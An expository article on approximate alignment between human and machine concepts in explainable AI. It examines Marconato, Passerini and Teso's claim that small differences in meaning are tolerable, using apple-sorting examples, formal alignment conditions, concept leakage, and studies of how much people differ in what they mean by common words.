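# Approximate alignment between machine and human concepts: how much difference in meaning communication can tolerate

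## The claim and the terms it uses

In *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argued that a person and a machine do not need to agree exactly on what words mean, and that how much they can differ depends on what the machine is for. Their paper belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the decisions of machine-learning systems understandable to people. For example, a machine on a packing line might photograph apples, sort them into ripe and unripe, and print a reason for each decision, such as "ripe, because red and soft". The reason helps only a reader who knows which apples the machine counts as red, and the reader may use the word a little differently. Approximate alignment means that the two uses differ only slightly.

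### Concepts, extensions and mismatch

A concept here is whatever an agent uses to sort things or assign them values. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define it as a function from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1, written c: X → [0,1]. For the apple sorter, X is the set of all photographs it could receive. A value of 0 means the concept is absent from the photograph, 1 means it is present, and values in between mean it is present to some degree. The machine's concept "red" might give 0.97 to a scarlet apple and 0.55 to a yellow one with a pink cheek. The definition doesn't depend on how the function works inside, so it fits a person's concept as well as a machine's.

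The extension of a word is the set of things an agent applies it to. For a graded concept c and a cut-off t, the extension is every x for which c(x) is at least t. The yellow apple with the pink cheek counts as red with a cut-off of 0.5 but not with 0.6. It is probably a borderline case, meaning that the word neither clearly applies to it nor clearly fails to apply. Two agents who give every apple the same value can still have different extensions for "red" if their cut-offs differ.

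A vocabulary is the set of named concepts that an agent uses to communicate. The sorter's might include "red", "green", "soft" and "bruised". Marconato and colleagues emphasize that vocabularies vary from person to person. For example, "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to the patient.

A mismatch is a difference between what two agents mean by the same word. Suppose a person and a machine both look at the same 1,000 apples. The person calls 400 of them red, the machine calls 420 red, and 380 apples are in both groups.

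| | Red to the machine | Not red to the machine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red to the person | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Not red to the person | 40 | 560 | 600 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

So 20 apples are red only to the person and 40 only to the machine. They classify 60 apples differently, even though their totals, 400 and 420, differ by only 20. Two agents could each call 400 apples red and have none of those apples in common. The two groups also cause different problems. A person who opens the crate marked "red" will come across some of the 40, but someone looking for red apples has no reason to search the other crate, which holds the 20.

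These counts cover 1,000 apples, but the concepts apply to every apple the person and the machine might ever see. The two could agree on the whole batch and still disagree about next year's harvest. A count of disagreements is therefore evidence about a mismatch between the concepts, and its strength depends on which apples were in the batch.

"Alignment" here means agreement in meaning between concepts with the same name. In AI research, the more familiar meaning is that a system acts in accordance with human values. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two and argue that agreement on concepts has to come first, because people and machines cannot agree on what to value while they divide the world into different concepts.

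### Two kinds of system

Early explanation methods mostly pointed at parts of the input. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a red sports car that a classifier marks as "positive". A map of the most influential pixels would highlight the car, but the reader couldn't tell whether it mattered that the object was a car, that it was red or that it was sporty. An explanation in words removes that ambiguity, provided the reader takes the words in the right sense. The 2023 claim covers both kinds of system that produce such explanations.

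A concept-based model makes its predictions from a layer of named concepts, which also serve as its explanation. The standard version comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). One function, g, turns the input x into values for concepts that people chose in advance, and a second function, f, turns those values into the prediction. The output is therefore f(g(x)), and the model can use only information that passes through the concepts. Training requires examples labelled with both the right answer and the right concept values. Koh and colleagues built such models to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from 10 clinical features, such as bone spurs, and to tell 200 bird species apart from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The best x-ray model had a slightly smaller error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441 on a four-step scale). The best bird model misclassified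 19.9% of birds, against 17.5% for an ordinary network.

In the apple sorter, f might be a weighted sum, with a weight of 3 for "red", 1 for "soft" and −2 for "green". An apple with the values 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 then scores 2.7 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 2.9, and the explanation is this list of contributions, with "red" at the top. A person who thinks the apple is hardly red can also intervene by changing 0.9 to 0.2, which lowers the score to 0.8. Koh and colleagues regard this kind of correction as the main strength of their models, and they found that it raised accuracy substantially. They add that it works only as far as the model's concepts match the true ones. If f has learned to rely on a "red" that means something else, the person's correction gives it a number on the wrong scale.

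Concept-based models now extend beyond small image classifiers. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, using a library of more than 33,000 named concepts.

A concept explainer looks for concepts inside a trained model without changing it. The best-known method is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), introduced by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find out whether "striped" matters to a network that recognises zebras, the user collects pictures of striped things (30 can be enough) and a set of random pictures. The method records the activity that both sets produce in one of the network's layers. A simple classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activity, and the direction at right angles to its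 dividing boundary stands for "striped". Next, the method shifts the activity for each zebra picture slightly in that direction and checks whether the network's zebra score rises. The result is the share of zebra pictures for which it does. Since any set of pictures will yield some direction, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and discard concepts whose results are inconsistent.

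Other explainers don't need a list of concepts. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, break a model's internal activity down into many components, only a few of which are active at once. According to *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers have applied them to large language models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, without having to define the concepts beforehand. However, the resulting components have no names. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty with image explainers in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*. One component may pick out the body of a guitar in one picture and the fretboard in the next, and a person has to decide what to call it. In their own method, a language model first proposes names, usually 25 for each class ("pointy ears" and "whiskers" for cats), and the search for components starts from those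 names.

### Why the words have to be shared

In both kinds of system, the explanation is a name with a number attached, and the reader supplies the meaning of the name. Marconato and colleagues use the term "name transfer" for attaching a human's name for a concept to the machine concept that matches it. A mismatch can arise whenever this is done. In a concept-based model, it can arise during training, through the examples that teach the machine what "red" is. In TCAV, it can arise through the pictures the user happens to collect, and in a sparse autoencoder, through the label someone writes on a component afterwards.

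The people who supply the names for concepts are often not the people who read the explanations. Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy annotations in the bird data by majority vote, so if more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. This is a sensible way to train a classifier, but it teaches the classifier to use "black wings" for a trait of the species, while a birdwatcher looking at a pale crow would use the words to describe that particular bird.

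A model can make correct predictions even when its concepts differ from ours. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, describe a model that has to tell whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. It can read every odd digit as 1 and every even digit as 0 and still always answer correctly. Only someone who inspects its concepts will notice that it has read a 7 as a 1.

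In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) call it a "strong and often unjustified assumption" that learned concepts mean what their names suggest. They propose a model whose meanings a person can inspect. The concept "red" is active exactly when some part of the picture looks like one of a few stored example images. If one of these images shows an orange apple, a person can see the mismatch and remove the image.

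An explainer may use "red" just as the reader does and still give a wrong account of what drives the model. This is a failure of faithfulness, which Marconato and colleagues treat as a separate problem, and the claim about tolerable mismatch does not cover it.

### What Marconato, Passerini and Teso claim

In section 5.1 of their paper, after formally defining alignment, the authors argue that perfect alignment is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a person to understand a machine's concepts. They say it is not sufficient because a reader may be inattentive, confused or overloaded, and they give two reasons why it is not strictly necessary.

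One claim is that approximate alignment is enough, since slight differences in meaning are "unlikely to have major effects on communication". People can measure the degree of mismatch and its impact, and the largest mismatch allowed then becomes "an application-specific variable". Later sections call this limit the tolerance.

The other reason is that only the concepts used in communication need to align. A machine that sorts apples by ripeness will use "red" in its explanations but never "blue", so its concept of blue can differ from ours by any amount. This is partial alignment, as distinct from approximate alignment, which permits a small mismatch in the meanings of the words the machine does use.

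The support for the first reason is thin. Marconato and colleagues cite one study of human concepts, *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* by Marti, Wu, Piantadosi and Kidd (2023), and say only that their view is "compatible with" the observation that people often communicate well without fully agreeing on meanings. Their paper reports no new data. The claim also does not follow from their mathematics, because none of their propositions bounds how much a mismatch of a given size harms communication. The claim is plausible, but they present it only as a remark in their discussion section.

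Kim and colleagues wrote something similar six years earlier. They describe interpretation as a translation from the machine's space of concepts to the human one, which "need not be perfect". They were thinking mainly of parts of the machine that no human word covers and human words with no counterpart in the machine. Whether a word and its counterpart can differ slightly in meaning is a separate question.

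### The argument in premises

The reasoning takes up only a few sentences in the paper. Written out in full, it runs as follows.

1. People differ in what they mean by the same words.
2. People communicate successfully all the same.
3. Mismatches between people and machines are relevantly similar to mismatches between people.
4. It is possible to measure a mismatch and its effect on communication.

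Hence, for each application, someone can set a limit on the mismatch.

The first premise is true only if the differences are in the meanings. Two people who sort the 1,000 apples will almost certainly produce different piles, but so may one person who sorts them twice. Only disagreement beyond this individual inconsistency counts as a mismatch. The mismatch must also occur among people who talk to one another, and in ordinary words like "red" as well as contested ones like "democracy".

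The claim that people succeed anyway needs a standard of success that does not require sameness of meaning, or it contradicts the first premise by definition. Its implications for machines also depend on how people succeed. The lesson carries over to a printed explanation if two speakers succeed because their words apply to mostly the same things. But if they succeed by correcting misunderstandings, as when one says "no, the other one", it carries over only to machines that can hold a conversation.

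Marconato and colleagues never state the third premise, but without it an observation about people has no bearing on machines. It requires the mismatches between a machine and a person to be similar in size to those between two people, and to occur in similar cases. It does not require the machine to think as people do. Suppose the 40 apples that only the machine calls red are all pinkish ones, which two people might also disagree about. Then the machine resembles another speaker with a slightly broader idea of red. If they are instead green apples with a red sticker, the table above would look exactly the same, but no human speaker makes that mistake and no listener would expect it.

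Rane and colleagues accept that people can communicate without having identical concepts. In their example, one person thinks of a sweet red apple and another of a tart green one, yet they understand each other well enough. They attribute this to the two people's similar experience of the world. A machine lacks much of that experience, so they think people can assume less about what it means by a word and should require stronger proof of alignment.

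The fourth premise requires measuring both the size of the mismatch and its effect on communication. The size is easier to measure in principle, since it takes a person to sort apples and a way to score the result. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, where they compare the components that sparse autoencoders find with concepts that people have annotated. The effect on communication is harder to measure because somebody has to observe what readers do with the explanations. The two measurements must also be related fairly consistently. If a mismatch of 60 apples sometimes does no harm and sometimes ruins the shipment, depending on which 60 they are, a limit on the number will not separate the safe cases from the dangerous ones.

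Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also depends on a decision about how much harm is acceptable, which no measurement can supply. A juice maker who wants ripe fruit may not care that 40 of the 420 apples in the "red" crate look yellow to him. A shop that pays extra for red apples will find nearly one in ten of them wrong. The paper introduces the conclusion with a stronger claim, that slight differences rarely matter. That claim is a forecast about applications in general, while the conclusion is only that each application has a limit that someone can find. An application with a limit of zero would count against the forecast but be consistent with the conclusion.

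## What perfect alignment would require

Describing alignment as approximate requires defining the exact standard it falls slightly short of. Marconato and colleagues define that standard as a property of how a person's concepts relate to a machine's.

### The world, the person and the machine

The definition starts with G, the factors in the world that determine what an input looks like. For a photograph of an apple, they include the pigments in the skin, the lighting and the biological processes of ripening. The person's concepts, H, might be redness and size, and can be very different from G. A colour-blind person can't tell apart some wavelengths that affect the photograph, and most people who can pick out a ripe apple know nothing about the biology of ripening. The machine's concepts, M, are those in the named layer of a concept-based model or those that an explainer extracts.

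The person and the machine look at the same photograph, and neither has access to the other's concepts. The definition uses a map, α, from the person's concepts, H, to the machine's concepts, M. Given the values of the person's concepts, α describes the values that the machine's concepts take, averaged over all the photographs that fit those given values. α describes a statistical relationship between two observers, so nothing inside the machine has to correspond to it.

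One of the paper's reviewers objected that there is usually no way to look up a person's concepts, so nobody can verify that a machine's concepts align with them. Marconato and colleagues replied that people can label examples with their own concepts. They concede that this is expensive but see no other way to establish that a machine's concepts are interpretable.

### Turning one knob

The definition is based on a test called name transfer, in which a person attaches a human name to the matching machine concept. In the thought experiment, the person has a set of knobs, one for each of their own concepts, and a display of the machine's concepts. Turning the "redness" knob makes an apple in a picture redder without changing its size. If one reading on the display changes in response, in a way the person can follow, they can label that reading "red".

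In their replies to the reviewers, Marconato and colleagues call this procedure "purely hypothetical" and don't expect anyone to carry it out in full. Alignment is meant to be a measurable property that guarantees the procedure would work.

### The two conditions

A machine is aligned if each concept it communicates with, M_j, can be written as

M_j = μ_j(H_π(j), N_j).

Here π(j) identifies the one human concept that M_j tracks, μ_j is the function that turns that concept's value into the machine's value, and N_j is random noise, independent of everything else. Marconato and colleagues first write this with the factors G in place of H, assuming the person understands some of the factors directly, then apply it to the person's own concepts. They impose two conditions.

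- **D1:** As long as H_π(j) stays fixed, M_j does not change, even if someone forcibly changes all the other concepts.
- **D2:** As H_π(j) increases, the average value of M_j either always rises or always falls.

Each human concept that the definition covers needs at least one machine counterpart. It may have several, as when a machine records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Suppose the person perceives an apple's redness r and size s, both between 0 and 1. Here are three ways a machine could compute its "red".

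| Machine's "red" | D1 | D2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| r² | Holds | Holds | The value rises whenever redness rises |
| 0.8r + 0.2s | Fails | Holds at any fixed size | Size affects the value too |
| 4r(1 − r) | Holds | Fails | The value rises until r = 0.5, then falls |

With the second formula, a small scarlet apple (r = 0.9, s = 0.1) and a large, duller one (r = 0.7, s = 0.9) both score 0.74, so a reader who sees 0.74 can't tell which kind of apple it was. The third formula doesn't use size, but it gives both a pale apple (r = 0.2) and a deep red one (r = 0.8) a score of 0.64.

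D1 alone is equivalent to disentanglement, a property that machine-learning researchers had long associated with interpretability. A representation is disentangled if each element carries information about at most one factor. The third formula meets this condition but is useless as a measure of redness. A machine can also fail D2 without losing any information. If it codes five grades of redness, from palest to deepest, as 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, someone with the key can recover every grade, but nobody could predict the fourth code from the first three. This is why Marconato and colleagues regard alignment as strictly stronger than disentanglement.

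Bortolotti and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the 2023 paper, later relaxed D2. Their standard, "intended semantics", allows any invertible recoding of each concept, so the scrambled grades would pass. This makes sense for concepts such as digits, where the order of the codes doesn't affect their meaning. In exchange, they require the part of the model that turns concepts into predictions to undo the recoding and then apply the correct rule, so that the model also predicts correctly on combinations missing from its training data.

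A machine can meet the 2023 conditions for perfect alignment and still disagree with a person about which apples are red. If the machine uses the first formula, r², and both parties call an apple red when their value is at least 0.5, an apple with r = 0.6 is red to the person but not to the machine, which gives it 0.36. The machine passes D1 and D2, but its "red" applies to fewer apples than the person's. Readers can correct for this if they see the number and know the scale, but not if they see only the word.

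The conditions also allow random error, because D2 concerns averages. A machine that labels 60% of red apples and 40% of all other apples "red", purely by chance, satisfies both conditions. Marconato and colleagues allowed for this noise because learned concepts are never exact. The conditions therefore restrict the kind of error a machine makes but barely limit how often it makes one. A machine can depart only slightly from D1 or D2 and still label many apples differently than a person would.

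### Blocks of concepts and concepts that cause one another

Some concepts are better compared as a group than one by one. A person might describe an object's position by its distance to the right and its distance up, while the machine uses polar coordinates, which are a distance from the origin and an angle. An object at (3, 4) is at distance 5 and an angle of about 53 degrees. Changing only the distance to the right changes both machine values, so D1 fails for each of them, although anyone who knows polar coordinates can convert one description into the other.

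For such cases, the paper defines alignment block by block. Each block of machine concepts may depend on only one block of human concepts, but mixing within a block is allowed. The second condition becomes that the conversion must be invertible on average and the person must be able to predict its results. A block containing "nose shape" and "sky colour" would be a bad one because changing the nose could alter the machine's values for the sky. Some invertible conversions are too complicated for anyone to follow. No formula determines which ones people can follow, so the paper suggests user studies.

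Human concepts can also cause one another. For example, heating a piece of metal changes its colour. Marconato and colleagues prove that block-wise alignment handles such effects correctly. If the machine has two readings for temperature and one for colour, heating the metal changes all three, while changing only its colour affects just the colour reading.

A problem remains if the machine has its own model of what causes what. Suppose its concepts of temperature and colour both match the person's, but its model contains no link between them. When someone heats real metal, both concepts change as they should. But if someone raises the temperature inside the machine's model, the colour there stays the same, so the person and the machine reach different conclusions about the colour. A stricter property, called an aligned causal abstraction, addresses this by requiring changes to the person's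 concepts and the machine's to have matching effects.

### Can a machine learn such concepts?

Several recent papers study conditions under which a machine is certain to learn the right concepts, apart from their order and scale. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves, for example, that under its assumptions the learned concepts equal the true ones up to reordering and an invertible transformation of each.

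Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, concentrate on name transfer. They start from a representation that another method has learned without labels, and use a small set of labelled examples to work out which machine variable corresponds to which human concept and how to convert one into the other. For conversions that are linear in chosen features, they prove how many labels are sufficient to keep the conversion error within a given tolerance. This number grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts, but with the inverse square of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance quadruples it.

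Their experiments also show that a variable can have the correct name and still capture its concept poorly. On simulated data with ten variables, their linear method matched every variable to the right concept from 20 labels when it started from a good representation. When it started from a poorer one, it got 41% of the matches wrong with 20 labels and none wrong with 10,000. Even with all the names correct, the poorer representation accounted for only 28% of the variation in the true variables, compared with 77% for the good one.

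The guarantee depends on an assumption that the 2023 paper rejects. Fokkema and colleagues assume that the person's concepts already match the causal variables in the world, except for their order and scale, or, in an extended version, that each concept corresponds to a group of those variables. The assumption may not hold for someone who judges apples by redness without knowing the biology.

Without such conditions, naming concepts after training can be impossible. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), a person can reverse a shuffle of the digits, such as a model consistently reading 4 as 8, but can't recover the digits if the model gives two of them the same code. The model described by Bortolotti and colleagues that reads every odd digit as 1 and every even digit as 0 has this problem. If each of its training pairs is both even, both odd, or odd followed by even,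 it can also learn to subtract the second code from the first and still get every training example right. It then gives the wrong answer, −1, for an even digit followed by an odd one. In Bortolotti and colleagues' experiments, existing methods often failed to learn the intended concepts, even with several standard remedies.

### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when a concept carries information it should not. Marconato and colleagues illustrate it with simple pictures of a white shape on a black background. A model learns the concepts "shape" and "size" from fully labelled pictures in which the shape is always in the centre. The concepts are then frozen and used for a new task, which is to tell whether a shape lies nearer the top-right or the bottom-left corner. A classifier given only the values for "shape" and "size" does better than chance, even though the answer depends only on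 position, which neither concept should encode.

In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) describe a similar experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues with handwritten digits. The model learned only two concepts, "4" and "5". The values it gave these concepts for pictures of other digits were enough to predict, better than chance, whether those digits were odd or even.

The 2023 paper measures leakage, Λ, as the difference in average log-likelihood between the best possible predictor that sees the concepts and the best one that doesn't. It sets position independently of shape and size before making this comparison. Otherwise, if large shapes tended to appear at the top right, even a perfectly good concept of size would reveal something about position, and this would count as leakage.

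Perfect alignment excludes leakage because, under D1, the machine's "shape" and "size" depend only on the real shape and size, plus independent noise. If position is independent of all of these, the two concepts contain no information about position, so Λ is zero.

The result holds only where D1 holds. A model may satisfy D1 for shapes in the centre and violate it for shapes near the edges, which were absent from its training data. GlanceNet, a model from the same researchers, handles this by rejecting unfamiliar inputs. A version trained on 4s and 5s rejects a 3 because the 3's internal representation is too far from either class, and rejects an 8 because the model cannot redraw the 8 accurately from its representation.

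### Does approximate alignment exclude it too?

If the machine passes on only yes-or-no concepts, a small mismatch does limit leakage. Suppose the machine's "red" differs from the person's for a fraction ε of apples. The extra information that the machine's word can carry about anything else is then at most

h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) bits,

where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For the 60 mismatches among 1,000 apples in the earlier example, this is about 0.33 bits. The limit grows with the number of concepts, however. A bird classifier with 112 attributes, each wrong for 1% of birds, could carry up to 9 extra bits, and it takes fewer than 8 to identify one of 200 species. A real model need not come anywhere near this limit, but small mismatches in each word do not rule out a large leak across the vocabulary.

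Graded values remove even this protection. If an apple counts as red from 0.5 upwards, the machine can give it 0.91 or 0.93 without changing its classification, and the part of the model that makes the prediction can use the difference as a signal. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, tested whether this happens by comparing pairs of models with almost identical accuracy on concepts and on the task. They replaced each model's predicted concepts with the true ones and measured how far its accuracy then fell below that of the same kind of predictor trained on true concepts.

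| Dataset | Concept accuracy of the two models | Shortfall with true concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table | 99.3% and 99.5% | 0 and 30.1 points |
| Simple 2D shapes | 99.3% and 99.2% | 0 and 13.9 points |
| 3D shapes | 100% and 100% | 0 and 67.4 points |

Both models in the last row also got essentially every task prediction right. But one of them did far worse than it should have when it received the correct concepts, because it relied on information hidden in the exact values. Anyone who judged alignment by how often the words were right would have rated the two models equal.

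*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains this using a distinction from information theory. A representation of "red" is sufficient if it keeps all the information about redness, and minimal if it contains nothing else. Concept accuracy is evidence of sufficiency but not of minimality. More labels do not completely solve the problem. Parisini and colleagues found that stronger training on the concepts reduced leakage in models with graded values but never eliminated it.

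One medical example of the danger is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the exact value it gives for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then unknowingly changes this hidden information.

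Researchers disagree on whether rounding every concept to yes or no prevents leakage. Parisini and colleagues treat leakage as absent by construction when the concepts are binary and the predictor has learned from true labels. Mahinpei and colleagues warn in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that leakage may always be an issue, whatever form the concepts take. Their warning seems right if errors follow a pattern. If a machine mistakes squares for circles mainly near the top-right corner, even its yes-or-no answers reveal something about position.

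Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is harmless and even necessary. A list of concepts is rarely complete. A model that must recognise reptiles but has no concept of "scales" can be accurate only if the missing information gets through another way. Espinosa Zarlenga shows that such a model can still respond properly to corrections, provided its training penalises wrong predictions when all the concepts have their true values.

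This is a good defence of leaky models as tools that people can correct. It is a weaker defence of their explanations, because someone who reads "ripe, because red and soft" still doesn't learn what leaked information the model used. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this, but points out that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if its list of concepts is incomplete.

### Why perfect alignment is not sufficient

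Even if every concept matched, an inattentive or overloaded reader could still misunderstand an explanation. Marconato and colleagues add that a message's presentation matters about as much as its content, but they leave the design of good interfaces to others.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) makes concept alignment only the first of several premises for interpretability. The concepts should also determine the prediction, so that changing the background in a photograph of an apple has no effect if the apple stays the same. And a person must be able to follow the rule that leads from concepts to prediction. No one can follow a rule with a thousand conditions joined by "and", even if every concept in it is perfectly aligned.

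*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival definition, based on conclusions rather than words. A model is interpretable to a user if translating the model's prediction gives the same result as translating the input and letting the user work out the answer. The paper treats interpretability as a matter of degree, since the two results may match for some inputs and not for others. This fits the idea of tolerance better than an all-or-nothing condition. Under this definition, a user who shares all the model's concepts but would draw different conclusions from them does not fully understand the model.

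### Partial alignment

The second reason why perfect alignment is not necessary is that partial alignment is enough. Concepts that never come up in messages, such as the apple sorter's "blue", do not have to match. Neither do individual values of a concept if they never occur. The concept "colour" has to match for red and green apples, but not for a blue one that the machine will never see. Marconato and colleagues require D1 and D2 only over the inputs that the machine will encounter, because these inputs determine which messages it can send.

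This is a stronger argument than the one about small differences, since a word that nobody uses can't mislead anyone. But it requires someone to know in advance which words the machine will use. That is easy for a sorter with four yes-or-no concepts, because there are only 16 possible combinations and a person could check an example of each. Checking whole inputs is much harder, as Barbiero and colleagues point out. A picture of just 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. They propose checking combinations of concepts instead, which works only if the concepts capture everything relevant to the task and already have sound translations into the person's terms.

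The list of words can also change. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that it is hard to identify in advance all the concepts future tasks will need. Even if the task stays the same, the inputs may change. Blue mould is a common rot in stored apples, and if "blue" is in the sorter's vocabulary, the first infected crate might produce the first explanation that contains it. Nobody would have checked what "blue" meant in the machine's explanations, even though an explanation matters most when something has gone wrong.

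A concept that never appears in a message can also affect one that does. Suppose the sorter has to assign exactly one colour to each apple. If its "blue" extends too far into purple, it will label dark purple-red apples "blue" instead of "red", and the person will notice that its "red" is too narrow. All the colours therefore have to match the person's wherever more than one could apply to the same apple. This problem doesn't arise if the machine scores each colour separately.

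A manufacturer can keep partial alignment safe by letting the sorter print only words that someone has checked, and sending an apple to a person when it would need any other word. When a language model has tens of thousands of named concepts and its users can ask about anything, it is much harder to say which concepts will never come up.

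## How much people differ in what they mean by the same word

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked every question twice to separate real mismatches between people from individual inconsistency. This is the only study of human concepts that Marconato and colleagues cite to support their claim.

### Seals, whales and penguins

The first experiment had 1,799 participants in the United States. Half of them judged ten animals (finch, robin, chicken, eagle, ostrich, penguin, salmon, seal, dolphin and whale), and the other half judged ten American politicians, from Abraham Lincoln to Donald Trump. Each participant had one target, such as "seal", and chose which of two others from the same list was more like it. The nine others form 36 pairs, and each pair came up twice. About 90 people judged each target.

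*How Much Do We Agree on What Words Mean?* (Lupyan, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2022) reports that 44% of people chose a whale over a penguin as the animal more like a seal. If everyone had the same concept of a seal and simply wavered, choosing the whale 44% of the time, a person who answered twice would give the same answer only 51% of the time (0.44² + 0.56²). When people did answer twice, they repeated their answer 88% of the time, averaged over all the questions. The rate for this question may be lower, but people clearly did more than waver. However, both answers came from the same session, so some participants may just have remembered their first answer.

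In the second experiment, sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals and politicians, and 1,000 others then said whether each of 105 adjectives applied to two of the animals or two of the politicians. They answered everything twice and gave the same answer 86% of the time. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, and that Trump is rich and not humble, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful and whether Trump is interesting. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that people who disagree about whether Trump is interesting may differ over the meaning of "interesting" rather than over Trump.

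Colour associations give a similar result. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people picked the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, from a set of 88 colours. Everyone did this twice. One person's two choices for a word were generally closer together than two different people's choices.

### Counting the variants of a meaning

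To find out how many different concepts there are of, for example, a seal, Marti and colleagues sorted the people who had judged each word into groups with similar answers. They used a statistical model called a Chinese restaurant process, named after the image of guests arriving one by one and choosing a table. Each new person joins an existing group with a probability proportional to its size, or starts a new one. When 89 people already have a group, the chance that the 90th starts another is 1 in 90, which keeps the number of groups small.

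A second part of the model rewards groups whose members answer alike. It allows for some inconsistency by assuming that two members of a group would agree on 88% of questions, which is how often people give the same answer when asked the same question twice. A computer then searches for groupings that score well on both parts of the model. Each group represents one variant of the word's meaning.

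The number of variants depends on the details of the model. Martí, the study's first author, applied an earlier version of the model to the same data in a 2021 dissertation, *Certainty and the Source of Misinformed Beliefs*, and found fewer variants.

| Variants per word | Martí, 2021 | Marti and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, by similarity | 4–10 | 5–13 |
| Politicians, by similarity | 7–12 | 9–19 |
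| Animals, by features | 5–8 | 6–11 |
| Politicians, by features | 6–11 | 6–16 |

The lowest counts are partly due to the method. With 90 people, the expected number of groups under the rule for starting new ones is about five before anyone has answered a question. If everyone had answered alike, though, the data would have brought the number down towards one. Martí also tested the assumption that people are less consistent than they seemed, repeating their answers only 80% of the time, and still found 3 to 12 variants for animals.

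A sample of 90 people will miss rare variants. To estimate how many, Marti and colleagues borrowed a formula from ecologists, who use it to estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they happen to catch. If many species turn up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up at all. In its basic form, the estimate is

S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂),

where S is the number of groups found, n is the number of people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ is the number with two. For example, if 90 people form 10 groups, of which four have one member and two have two, the estimate is 10 + (89/90) × 16/4, or about 14. The study used a refined version that also takes account of groups of three and four.

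The main finding is that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning. Estimates for individual words range more widely, from about 5 to 50 in the first experiment and from 6 to 66 in the second.

Many of these variants could be rare enough to make no practical difference. A better guide is the chance that two randomly chosen people belong to the same group, which was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians. This measure is still crude, because it treats any two people in different groups as equally different, whether they disagree on five questions or on twenty.

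Marti and colleagues also estimate that, for every word, the probability that everyone shares a single concept is close to zero. Murthy and colleagues, citing that study, give the probability of more than one concept as only 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. These figures conflict, and neither paper explains why.

### The 50% agreement figure

Marti and colleagues report that agreement between people averaged 50%, with a range from 33% to 62%, and conclude that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree. The 50% figure is probably a mistake, but Murthy and colleagues repeat both the number and the interpretation.

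Suppose a share p of people choose one of two answers. Two random people both choose it with probability p², and both choose the other with probability (1 − p)². The probability that they agree is therefore

p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)².

The last term can't be negative, so agreement can't fall below 50%. (In a group of exactly 90 people it can fall to 49.4%, because nobody is paired with themselves.) An average of 33% for any word is therefore impossible. An overall average of 50% would require almost every question to split people evenly, but the study also reports answers that almost nobody else gave. On those questions nearly everyone chose the other answer, so nearly all pairs of people agreed.

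Marti and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the figure, and it doesn't appear in the dissertation. It could be p itself, the share of people who chose a particular option, such as the one listed first. That share could easily range from 33% to 62%, but it wouldn't measure agreement. If 33% of people choose one of the two options, two people agree 56% of the time. Or the figure could be corrected for chance, so that 0% means no better than coin-tossing. In that case, 50% would correspond to actual agreement of about 75%.

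The grouping results allow a rough estimate of how often two people actually agree. Suppose two people in the same group agree on 88% of questions, and two people in different groups agree on only 50%, as they would by chance. If 14% of pairs share a group, overall agreement is 0.14 × 88% + 0.86 × 50%, or about 55%. If 70% do, it is about 77%. Agreement would then be 55% to 77% for animals and, by the same calculation, 55% to 63% for politicians. These estimates are probably too low, because people in different groups will still agree on easy questions, such as whether a finch is more like a robin or a whale.

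The error makes people look more divided than they were, but it doesn't affect the evidence that they differ, because the grouping model uses the individual answers, not the 50% figure.

### People expect more agreement than there is

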